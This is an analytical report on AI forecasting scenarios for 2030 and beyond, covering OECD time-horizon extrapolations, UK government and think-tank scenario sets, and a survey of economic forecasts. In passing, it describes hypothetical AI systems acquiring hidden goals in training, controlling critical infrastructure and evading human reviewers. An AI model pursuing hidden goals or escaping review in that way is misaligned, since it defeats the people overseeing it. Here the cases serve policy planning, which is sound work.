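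The team calls the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends heavily on it. The curve would reach infinity after 23 months if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and after 233 months if each took 3% less. The team estimates that the scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30% and in 2034 at 3%. Even without acceleration, the seven-month doubling trend would get there by 2037, though energy limits might slow it after 2030.

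Starting the rules in October 2025 closely reproduces the published software engineering figures, apart from rounding. The table also shows when each path reaches 16 hours.

| Scenario | Time for each doubling | Reaches 16 hours | Mid-2030, calculated | Mid-2030, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One doubling, then none | Never | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | 30% longer than the last | November 2027 | 2.4 days | 2 days |
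| Continues | Always seven months | June 2027 | 24 days | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 10% less than the last | April 2027 | 10 years | More than a month |

The top two scenarios look much closer in the published figures than they are in the calculation, because the team caps the published time horizons at one month. It assumes that time horizons are no longer a useful measure beyond that length. Its month is 43,830 minutes, or about 30 days of 24 hours, which equals about 18 weeks of full-time work at 40 hours a week. Reading it as a month of full-time work would underestimate the forecast by a factor of more than four.

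### Measured horizons and the four paths

On all four paths, the time horizon should have doubled once, to 4.6 hours, by May 2026. That month METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, at least about three and a half times as long. Even the Progress Accelerates path would not have reached 16 hours for almost another year. In software engineering, AI had therefore overtaken every path within seven months of the evidence cut-off.

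Part of the gap arose because Hobbs and colleagues started their calculation from an older horizon of 137 minutes, although they report elsewhere in the paper that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 217 minutes. Paths starting from GPT-5's horizon on its release date would have reached between 7 and 9 hours by May 2026, still well short of 16 hours.

The size of the lead is uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end would be below the Progress Continues path if that path began with GPT-5. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones early in 2026, so the new figures are not strictly comparable with the 137 minutes.

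For software, these results rule out the plateau near 2025 levels that Progress Stalls describes, but not a later one. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop.

The other three outcomes for 2030 remain possible. From 16 hours in May 2026, AI horizons would need to double fewer than two more times in four years to reach the 2.4 days in Progress Slows. Reaching the 24 days in Progress Continues would take one doubling about every nine months, slower than the original trend. If horizons kept doubling every four months, close to the recent rate, they would reach nearly nine years by mid-2030. That is almost as long as in Progress Accelerates, and it requires no further acceleration. A planner who waited for doubling times to shorten further before preparing for that scenario could therefore miss it.

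The scenarios also cover more than software, so a 16-hour software horizon doesn't establish that AI has reached level 4 in creativity or metacognition. Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. Naam argues that horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

The paths for computer use, web navigation and simulated robotics all start at around two minutes. If difficulty rises as little between 2 and 30 minutes for these tasks as Fithian found for software, the first few doublings could come easily and be of little use in predicting the later ones.

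### What the experts expected

The nine interviewees, who included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were specialists in computer science or robotics from four continents. The performance they expected by 2030 matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought Progress Accelerates or even superintelligence was plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people within decades. They expected faster progress in mathematics, programming and work on computers than in robotics, creativity and long-term planning. They regarded memory and learning as a key weakness, and were unsure whether existing methods could fix it or whether researchers would find new ones.

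The interviewers asked what AI would and wouldn't be able to do, how much human help it would need and when, if ever, it would surpass people. In their eight standard questions, they never asked for a probability or for the effect of one particular breakthrough. Planners need numbers for both the chance of entering a branch and the outcome if that happens, so the answers can't supply either one.

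Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities for their four scenarios because they considered the future too uncertain to assign them accurately. They also note that the scenarios don't cover every plausible future, so the probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. They describe the set as a baseline for policy discussions, meaning a shared range of reference scenarios rather than a forecast. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office (GO-Science), likewise presents its scenarios as tools, not predictions.

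This caution is understandable, but it leaves readers to assign their own probabilities. Some will probably start by treating the four scenarios as equally likely, which puts Progress Accelerates at 25%. The experts' expectations suggest that the middle two deserve more weight than the extremes, and the paper could have made that clearer in its summary. Calling every scenario and variant plausible also does little to help a government with a limited budget choose which to prepare for first.

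### Use in the International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reprints the OECD's scenarios to show how differently AI might develop by 2030, and concludes that governments need contingency plans for several of them. The report is a review of the evidence on advanced AI that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

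The reprint keeps each scenario's description, causes and historical analogue, but omits the indicator scores, the extrapolated horizons and all eight variants. Policymakers who read only this version see scenarios in which AI as a whole progresses faster or slower, but not Forgetful AI or any other case in which one missing ability changes what AI can do.

The two documents can also appear to disagree about how long a task AI will be able to complete by 2030, mostly because their estimates require different success rates. In the reprinted Progress Continues, AI can do many tasks that take people a month, yet Bengio and colleagues write elsewhere that current trends lead to software tasks of several days by 2030. The OECD extrapolation uses a 50% success rate, whereas the several-day figure uses 80%. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that requiring 80% makes the tasks AI can complete five to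 ten times shorter, which would reduce their 24 days to roughly two and a half to five.

Where the documents agree, their support for each other is less independent than it might seem. Seven of the nine people interviewed for the OECD paper also worked on the safety review, Bengio as its chair and the other six as senior advisers.

Bengio and colleagues add some of the probabilities that the scenarios lack. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. None of the OECD scenarios provides a conditional forecast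 like this for a named event.

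## Scenario sets from the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations

The OECD sorted its scenarios mainly by how far AI advances. The UK government's science office (GO-Science) and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also wanted theirs to differ in who controls AI, how safe it is and how governments respond. Combining these uncertainties produces too many futures to write up, so both organisations used morphological analysis, a method for listing the combinations and narrowing them to a few.

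Planners list the most important uncertainties and give each a small number of possible values. They form every combination of those values, remove the inconsistent ones, group the rest into a few types of future, and write a story for each type. With n uncertainties and k values for each, there are kⁿ combinations, but planners can test the values in pairs instead of reading every combination. For example, nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations but only 144 pairs of answers, and each impossible pair removes many combinations at once.

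The method can produce futures that nobody would have thought of, but it only combines what is on the list. If planners leave a sudden breakthrough off the list, no combination will include it.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations built its 2025 scenarios on nine yes-or-no parameters.

| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average paying jobs |
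| Automated AI research | AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, whether or not developers use it that way |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method gives AI its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
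| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on AI development |

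One of the Centre's rules excludes scenarios that combine escalating rivalry with no automated AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. The rule fixes two of the nine answers and leaves two options for each of the other seven, so it removes 2⁷, or 128, of the 512 combinations.

A second rule removes worlds with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, and a third removes one pairing of open-weight models with guardrails. Each of these also covers 128 combinations. The last rule removes worlds that have a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead but no multilateral agreement. It covers only 64 combinations because it fixes three answers. These counts add up to 448, but some combinations break more than one rule, so the four rules together remove 302 and leave 210.

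Some of the rules exclude consistent worlds. The Centre dropped worlds with neither automated research nor solved alignment because misaligned AI would be less dangerous there. That is a reason to ignore the alignment question in worlds without automated research, but the rule instead keeps only those in which somebody has solved alignment. The Centre also left out worlds in which anyone can download a powerful model but nobody does great harm with one, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. It didn't consider such worlds unlikely. As printed, the rule excludes the opposite case, in which the guardrails are inadequate, but this is probably a mistake, since one of the finished scenarios is about that case.

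The front-runner rule is also too broad, because it removes a possible future in which the front-runner is Chinese. The two answers are compatible in that case, but they conflict if the front-runner is American, because an American company a year ahead of everyone would give the US more than a narrow lead over China.

The rules also raised the share of combinations that include automated AI research, from half of the original 512 to 168 of the remaining 210, or 80%. The share rose because two of the rules apply only to combinations without automated research, so the increase doesn't mean that AI research is more likely to be automated.

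The Centre then used judgment to narrow the 210 combinations to about ten. Its researchers picked out the futures they considered essential, such as a conflict between the US and China, and asked whether changing another parameter would affect policy. If it wouldn't, they merged the combination into an existing story. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The Centre's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each, arranged by how fast AI progresses and how few developers control it.

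### The discontinuity that was left out

The Centre's list of candidates included a "discontinuous take-off", defined as a leading developer going from 50% automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. This is one of the most precise definitions of a discontinuity in any AI scenario project, but no scenario uses it.

Candidate parameters had to pass two tests. The first was decision relevance, meaning that a change in the parameter would alter major choices, such as where to invest billions or what safety researchers should work on. The Centre for Future Generations says 25 candidates passed this test, including discontinuous take-off, though its tables list only 22. The second test was causal independence, for which the Centre wanted parameters from the middle of the causal chain that would each add something distinct to the scenarios. It rejected downstream candidates,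 such as job losses, because they mostly result from other parameters, and upstream ones, such as a global recession, because they matter mostly by making other parameters more or less likely.

The Centre classed discontinuous take-off as upstream because it "mostly leads to a higher chance of misalignment". On this view, once a scenario states whether developers have solved alignment, it hardly matters how suddenly superintelligence arrived. This is not a good enough reason, because the speed of take-off has other important effects.

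The speed of take-off affects the race between developers. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader has automated half of its research. If the leader needs three years to go from there to superintelligence, the rival will be close behind throughout. If the leader needs a month, it will have superintelligence two months before the rival has automated half of its research. The Centre counts a developer as a clear front-runner only if it leads by a year, but in a discontinuous take-off a lead of a few weeks could be decisive.

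Speed also determines how much time governments have. Twenty countries could not negotiate a binding agreement in a month. The RAND researchers propose that planners revise their assumptions once AI has automated more than half of AI research, but that would leave planners less than a month to do it.

The Centre didn't apply the test consistently either. One of its two reasons for keeping the front-runner parameter was that a large lead would give a developer more time to work on alignment. If affecting alignment makes one parameter upstream, it should count against the front-runner parameter too.

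Yes-or-no parameters are badly suited to representing speed. If AI does half of the research and people do the rest at their old pace, research can at most double in speed. Tripling it, as the Centre's automation parameter requires, means automating at least two thirds. A discontinuous take-off would cross that threshold within a month and a gradual process might take five years, but both would change the parameter from "no" to "yes" and produce the same combinations.

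A better argument for the exclusion than the Centre's is that a tenth parameter would have doubled the number of combinations to 1,024, and that a story that is over within a month gives policymakers very few decisions to think about. But they would then have to make the important decisions beforehand, which is a good reason to give them the scenario.

The definition would also have excluded other sudden breakthroughs. *AI 2027* takes nine months to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, which is too long to qualify. Byrnes's small group might go from an obscure algorithm to superintelligence in a week without ever automating half of its research.

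### The Centre's Take-off and Plateau

The Centre wrote a scenario called Take-off, but the acceleration in it is gradual. For this scenario, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AI's existing abilities in reasoning, coding and producing training data are enough for it to start improving itself, so the story needs no new invention. The scenario also assumes that companies keep building enormous data centres, governments back their national champions and competition leaves little time for safety work.

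By mid-2026 in Take-off, AI agents have doubled the pace of work on algorithms, but overall innovation is only 1.5 times as fast because companies lack the computing power to run more experiments. By 2028, AI runs research almost by itself. The two endings, which extend to 2032, differ in whether the AI really has the goals its developers intended. In this report's terms, the scenario is a change of slope. Anyone with access to the companies would have about two years of warning.

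The Centre also uses METR's RE-Bench to chart the automation of research in each scenario. The benchmark has seven research tasks, on which the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. In Take-off, it reaches 1.21 by the end of 2025 and then rises by 0.2 to 0.25 a year until it reaches about 1.7, which indicates fully autonomous research. The arrival of superintelligence adds only about 0.1, less than an ordinary year's gain, because the benchmark has almost reached its ceiling.

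The Centre's best example of a breakthrough branch is in its slowest scenario, Plateau. A shortage of good training data has held AI back. In early 2027, a company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt, using a new training method and five times as much computing power as any public model. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, and AI shares collapse. In the other, it works reliably for much longer than earlier models. Policymakers treat this as an isolated success, but within a year an open-weight competitor has caught up, outsiders have removed its safeguards and criminals are using it for automated hacking.

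Readers can compare what happens with and without the breakthrough. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the breakthrough's effect, because FrontierAI changes both the amount of computing and the method, and because most of the later damage comes from the open release. Still, planners can learn more about a technical surprise from these two endings than from Take-off, where the acceleration begins before the endings diverge.

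### The UK scenarios, from 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science developed its first set of scenarios in 2023, in time for that November's AI Safety Summit. For *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), its staff consulted more than 70 experts and grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five large ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and eliminated the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five that made the most diverse and interesting set, so even a likely combination could be dropped because it resembled another.

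The Government Office for Science listed superintelligence as a "wildcard", an outcome that was possible but not likely by 2030, rather than as one of the five scenarios. The wildcard involves an AI system that improves itself repeatedly until it exceeds all humans at all cognitive tasks. The office suggested using it as a shock to test plans against.

In June 2026, GO-Science published a new edition. The office separated the effect on jobs from the use of AI, making six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5. That allows 15,625 (5⁶) combinations, but the office doesn't report another round of elimination. It mostly reworked the existing five scenarios, merging two dangerous high-capability ones to make room for Augmented Growth, a more hopeful future in which AI mostly helps people do their jobs. The first edition had deliberately left out anything so favourable.

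| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Take-Off brings much of the old wildcard into the main set. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and larger training runs, better algorithms and better supporting software also contribute. The systems learn continually and can pursue goals over any length of time. As in the Centre's Take-off, no single invention starts the acceleration, and GO-Science doesn't say how sudden it is.

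In Take-Off, the leading system has also acquired hidden goals in training and controls critical infrastructure, the US and China are in an arms race, and unemployment is higher than in a recession. So the only scenario with the highest capability score also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. A department that finds its policy failing in Take-Off can't tell whether the cause is very capable AI, AI that deceives people or a hostile world. It could find out with a variant that keeps capability at 5 but raises security to 4, but the published set doesn't include one.

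### Breakthroughs after a slowdown

The UK set's most useful warning about sudden breakthroughs is in Slow Burn, its least dramatic scenario. Progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing, data and existing designs, and AI investment falls. In its outlook to 2040, GO-Science warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" by a later breakthrough. A slowdown would suggest that AI needs a fundamentally new design, and developers would keep looking for one, perhaps with less dependence on scale. If they found it, organisations might have had more time to prepare or might have stopped paying attention.

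In Slow Burn, cuts in investment have also reduced safety research, which is a reason to expect the worse outcome. If a breakthrough came in the 2030s, fewer people would be working on the dangers, and most governments would have spent years planning for modest progress.

GO-Science gives a second warning in its outlook for Transformation Economy, a scenario in which AI already does much of AI research by 2030. Fully automating that research could suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts. Both breakthroughs would come after the scenarios end, and each gets only a short paragraph, so a department that uses only the 2030 narratives will miss them.

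### Testing a policy against the scenarios

GO-Science wants policymakers to use the set mainly for stress-testing. In a stress test, policymakers take a proposed policy, ask how it would perform in each scenario, and look for changes that would help in several of them.

Suppose a department proposes that a person must approve every important decision an AI system makes in a public service. In Slow Burn this works well, because AI still needs regular human help. It also works in Augmented Growth, though many workers are losing skills because they rely on AI. In Transformation Economy, people still approve the big decisions but overrule AI less and less. In Take-Off, they almost always approve recommendations they can hardly understand, so the rule gives no protection against a system with hidden goals. The department might keep the rule and add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the reviewer's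 understanding, such as the ability to run the service without AI.

GO-Science also recommends backcasting, in which policymakers choose a future they want and work backwards to find the steps that would lead there. It also recommends testing plans against shocks, which it divides into policies that unexpectedly fail, trends that unexpectedly stop and events that nobody expected. A capability breakthrough would fit naturally among these shocks, but none of the three examples in the 2026 edition is one. The example of an unexpected event is worldwide agreement on safety standards.

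The scenarios are also supposed to support contingency planning and early warning. GO-Science tells users to ask how they would know the world was moving towards one of the futures, and what they would need to measure. It doesn't suggest warning thresholds, so each department has to set its own. This could be difficult in Take-Off, where the US government gets the best systems first, close allies get limited access several months later, and the public uses systems about six months behind the best. A department that monitored only public products would notice the take-off about six months late.

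Both editions leave out new UK government policies. If a scenario already included a British law on AI, departments couldn't use it to compare that law with the alternatives. The Government Office for Science called this design "policy off" and admitted that nobody should expect the government to do nothing until 2030. Each scenario therefore assumes something that almost certainly won't happen, and all of them look somewhat worse than a forecast would. The 2026 edition breaks the rule once, in Augmented Growth, where the EU and the Five Eyes countries (an intelligence alliance that includes the UK) have agreed on safety standards. Departments therefore can't use that scenario to test whether Britain should join such an agreement.

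### How the health department used them

GO-Science says departments across government use the scenarios, but the 2026 edition describes only one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them to test its strategies for health and care. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended each further into the future. Staff then compared the scenarios' effects on the health and care systems, patients, the workforce and equality. They also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to check whether the results were credible.

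The department dropped both slow scenarios because it took high AI capability as its baseline. It thought the important question was how Britain would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That is a sensible way to study the strains advanced AI would put on hospitals, but it is less suitable for deciding how much to spend on AI, because no scenario remains in which the technology disappoints. Dropping the slow scenarios also removed the warning that a breakthrough could follow a slowdown.

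The department's own staff provided the case study, which explains how they adapted the scenarios but doesn't name any policy that changed as a result. It is good evidence that a department can use the set, but not that using it led to better decisions.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

GO-Science hopes that its scenarios will become a "shared baseline" for the whole government, but it doesn't tell departments how likely a breakthrough is, because estimating likelihoods was outside the project's scope. It argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it rather than which future was most probable.

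There are good reasons not to give these scenarios probabilities. A full scenario makes so many claims that at least one is almost certain to be wrong. Even if each of the six scores in a UK scenario had a 60% chance of being right, given that the ones before it were right, all six would be right only 4.7% of the time (0.6⁶). GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so their probabilities wouldn't add up to 100% or mean very much. They would also apply only to a world without new British policies. And readers might ignore a scenario labelled 5%, though it was written to make them consider it.

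But departments still have to make choices, and a choice usually implies a probability. Suppose policy A is worth 6 in every scenario except Take-Off, where it loses 40, while policy B is worth 3 in all of them. A department that wants to avoid the worst outcome will choose B. So will one that treats the five scenarios as equally likely, because A then has an expected value of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 40, or −3.2. Yet A is better on average if the probability of Take-Off is below 3/46, or about 6.5%. Both departments have made a decision that depends on how likely Take-Off is without discussing its likelihood.

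The health department, for example, treated high capability as given, which gave Slow Burn and Open Frontier no weight. It may have had good reasons, but without published probabilities nobody could point out that it was discarding, say, a third of the likely futures.

Both organisations excluded combinations they considered implausible, and the first UK edition called superintelligence by 2030 possible but not likely. Because they judged likelihood when choosing what to include, their refusal to judge the likelihood of the scenarios they kept is harder to defend.

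The case for withholding probabilities is much stronger for complete narratives than for their parts. GO-Science groups its five scenarios into three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030. These cover nearly every possibility without overlapping, so forecasters could divide 100% among them. Forecasters could also assign probabilities to the Centre's parameters, because a question such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold by a given date has a reasonably clear answer. The Centre could easily have asked Kokotajlo for estimates, since he was one of its 20 advisers and has offered a rough yearly probability for a breakthrough.

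The forecasters should not be people who have just spent a workshop imagining the scenarios, since vivid stories tend to inflate people's probability estimates. The forecasters' estimates would still be rough, perhaps ranging from 2% to 30% for Take-Off. Even that range would be useful in the example above, because policy A is better at one end and policy B at the other. The department would know that its choice depended on the chance of a take-off, and could look for a third policy that does reasonably well in both cases.

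## A survey that asked for baseline and conditional forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of numbers the UK scenarios lack. Respondents divided 100% probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also forecast the American economy in each case and gave an unconditional forecast that allowed for all three. Planners can therefore see how likely forecasters think each branch is and what they expect to follow from it.

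The Forecasting Research Institute worked on the survey with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. One co-author is Philip Tetlock. In his earlier research, experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 100% after a scenario exercise.

### The respondents and the questions

The survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts were paid $100 an hour. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, and the researchers dropped 26 who didn't meet their criteria.

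The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to under-represented participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary with the same title as the paper, calls the participants "leading economists". Only two came from the paper's category of well-known economists, which includes Nobel laureates, and the other 67 study AI, growth or technological change.

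The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Outperforms all freelance software engineers |
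| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Other examples | Tops up an online grocery order | Drives taxis anywhere a person could | Writes prize-worthy books and negotiates the contracts |

An ability counted only if AI could match the current cost and reliability of human work. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay the use of those abilities. AI progress could be rapid in one row and slow in another, so respondents estimated which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match.

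Each economic question listed the unconditional forecast first, followed by the slow, moderate and rapid cases. The printed questionnaire puts the scenario probabilities before the economic questions. Respondents who followed that order had already read about robots and AI novelists when they gave their unconditional forecasts, and such descriptions can make an outcome seem more likely. The survey website also displayed past economic data prominently, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have kept the forecasts too close to history.

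### The forecasts for 2030 and 2050

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The other groups' averages for rapid progress were similar, at 12.6% for superforecasters, 16.1% for AI experts and 18.1% for the public. Individual economists differed more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave rapid progress 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

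The 14% is the probability of the rapid scenario, which is defined by a level of ability. AI could reach that level through a discontinuity, a change of slope or an unusually good run of ordinary progress, so the 14% is not the probability of a sudden breakthrough. A breakthrough that transformed software but did not improve robots might also leave the world closer to the moderate scenario.

The next table shows each group's median forecasts for 2030. Growth is the average yearly rise in real output from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions, who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

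| Forecasts for 2030 | Growth, unconditional | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, unconditional | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |

For 2050, growth is the yearly average from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050.

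| Forecasts for 2050 | Growth, unconditional | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, unconditional | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 3.0% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and a few differ slightly from those in its charts. In the abstract, Karger and colleagues report growth of around 4% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, which is the median for economists and AI experts combined. The median for economists alone is 3.5%.

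If yearly growth rose gradually to 3.5%, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than under the unconditional forecast. But no group's median came anywhere near the 30% yearly growth that some writers on advanced AI have discussed. To explain their forecasts, economists most often mentioned the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

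The economists' unconditional forecast for 2030 is higher than most official and commercial forecasts. Eight of the nine such forecasts that the researchers collected lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, close to the 2.0% that the economists expect if AI progress is slow. A planner who uses an official forecast as the baseline may therefore be unknowingly assuming something close to slow progress, although official forecasters could have reached the same number for other reasons.

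The 2050 figures need more care, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030. Even if progress is slow until then, a breakthrough could come in the next twenty years. The slow-progress forecasts for 2050 therefore allow for advanced AI, so the gap between the slow and rapid cases probably understates how much it would affect the economy.

### Whether the forecasts add up

The table puts the economists' median forecasts and average probabilities into the mixture formula, which weights each branch by its probability.

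| Economists | Slow (38.6%) | Moderate (47.4%) | Rapid (14.0%) | Weighted average | Stated unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The forecasts are largely consistent with one another, and the small differences aren't necessarily mistakes. The formula holds exactly for expected values, but the survey collected medians. The researchers also took the median of each column separately, so the economist with the median forecast for slow progress may not be the one with the median forecast for rapid progress.

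An example with three invented forecasters shows how much this can matter. For simplicity, it has only one branch, and each forecaster's answers are internally consistent.

| Forecaster | Chance of the branch | Growth without it | Growth with it | Unconditional growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 3% | 2.1% |
| B | 20% | 2% | 8% | 3.2% |
| C | 60% | 2% | 8% | 5.6% |

The average chance of the branch is 30%, and the median growth rates are 2% without it and 8% with it. Weighting the growth rates by that chance gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8, or 3.8%, but the median unconditional forecast is 3.2%. A planner who saw only the group's figures might wrongly conclude that somebody had made an error.

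The survey's AI experts show a gap of this size in their forecasts of 2050 growth, with a weighted average of about 3.7% against a stated 3.0%. A quarter of their unconditional forecasts are 5.5% or higher, so a minority expects very fast growth, which raises an average much more than a median.

The check is also too weak to show that economists allowed for rapid progress in their unconditional forecasts. For 2050, averaging only the slow and moderate cases gives 2.4%, and including the rapid case gives 2.6%. The economists' stated forecast was 2.5%.

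Individual answers provide a better test. Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's probabilities added up to 100% and whether the conditional forecasts were consistent with the unconditional one. They invited anyone who failed a check to revise their answers, and the revisions changed the group results only slightly. When the researchers fitted full probability distributions to the economists' answers, they still had to discard some because the unconditional forecast was too narrow to contain the person's own rapid scenario. The discarded share was 11% to 21%, depending on the question, according to the main text, but about 6% to 16% according to an appendix table.

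### How much the branch explains

The researchers used these distributions to estimate how much of the uncertainty about the economy comes from not knowing which branch will occur. They measured uncertainty by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and combined slow and moderate progress into one case.

Drawing a branch at random according to its probability, then an economist, and then an outcome from that economist's forecast gives a distribution of outcomes. For growth in 2030, individual economists' uncertainty within a branch accounted for 78.7% of the variance in that distribution, disagreement between economists about the same branch for 16.1%, and differences between branches for only 5.1%. The figures for 2050 growth were much the same.

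The last share is small partly because rapid progress is unlikely. When two branches have probabilities p and 1 − p, and their expected outcomes differ by d, the difference between them contributes

p(1 − p)d²

to the variance. Economists expect growth to be about one percentage point higher with rapid progress, so the contribution is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12. The total variance is about 2.2, which makes the share roughly 5%. The gap would have to exceed four percentage points before the branch accounted for half of the variance.

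Learning today whether AI progress will be rapid would therefore improve a forecast of growth in 2030 only slightly on average. It would reduce the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46. If the answer were "rapid", the standard deviation would rise to 1.98, because economists are less sure what would happen in that case.

Separating slow from moderate progress would make the branches look somewhat more informative. Both scenarios are fairly likely, and their median growth forecasts for 2030 differ by 0.6 points. By a rough calculation, separating them would raise the share of uncertainty due to the branches from 5% to 8% or 9%, with the rest still within the branches.

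The survey's results contradict the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress contributed only 0.3% of the variance in 2030 growth. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, an economist who gives it a 20% chance and one who gives it 6.7% will differ by only about 0.13 points in their overall growth forecasts. The economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario vary much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

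Cunningham could reply that the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have pictured AI that barely met the description while another pictured AI far beyond it. The calculation would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that this could weaken the contrast, but they think the effect was limited because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Their conclusion seems right for these economists, but they may have had too few respondents with extreme expectations to test Cunningham's argument fully.

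Forecasting the branch can be useful even if it accounts for only a small share of the variance. Variance measures average error, whereas a government may care most about a few very bad outcomes. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that participation in 2050 will be below 45%, meaning tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. A government that would change its pension or benefit system only in that case could gain a lot from knowing early that it was in the rapid branch. It would then need to find out how quickly employers were adopting AI, since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the economy's response.

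### Testing retraining inside the branch

The survey also shows how a planner can test a policy within a branch. Respondents estimated the effects of six policies, one at a time, first for the world they expected and then assuming rapid progress. One policy was a retraining programme, paid for by a small payroll tax, that would offer displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for up to two years, along with careers advice and help with moving.

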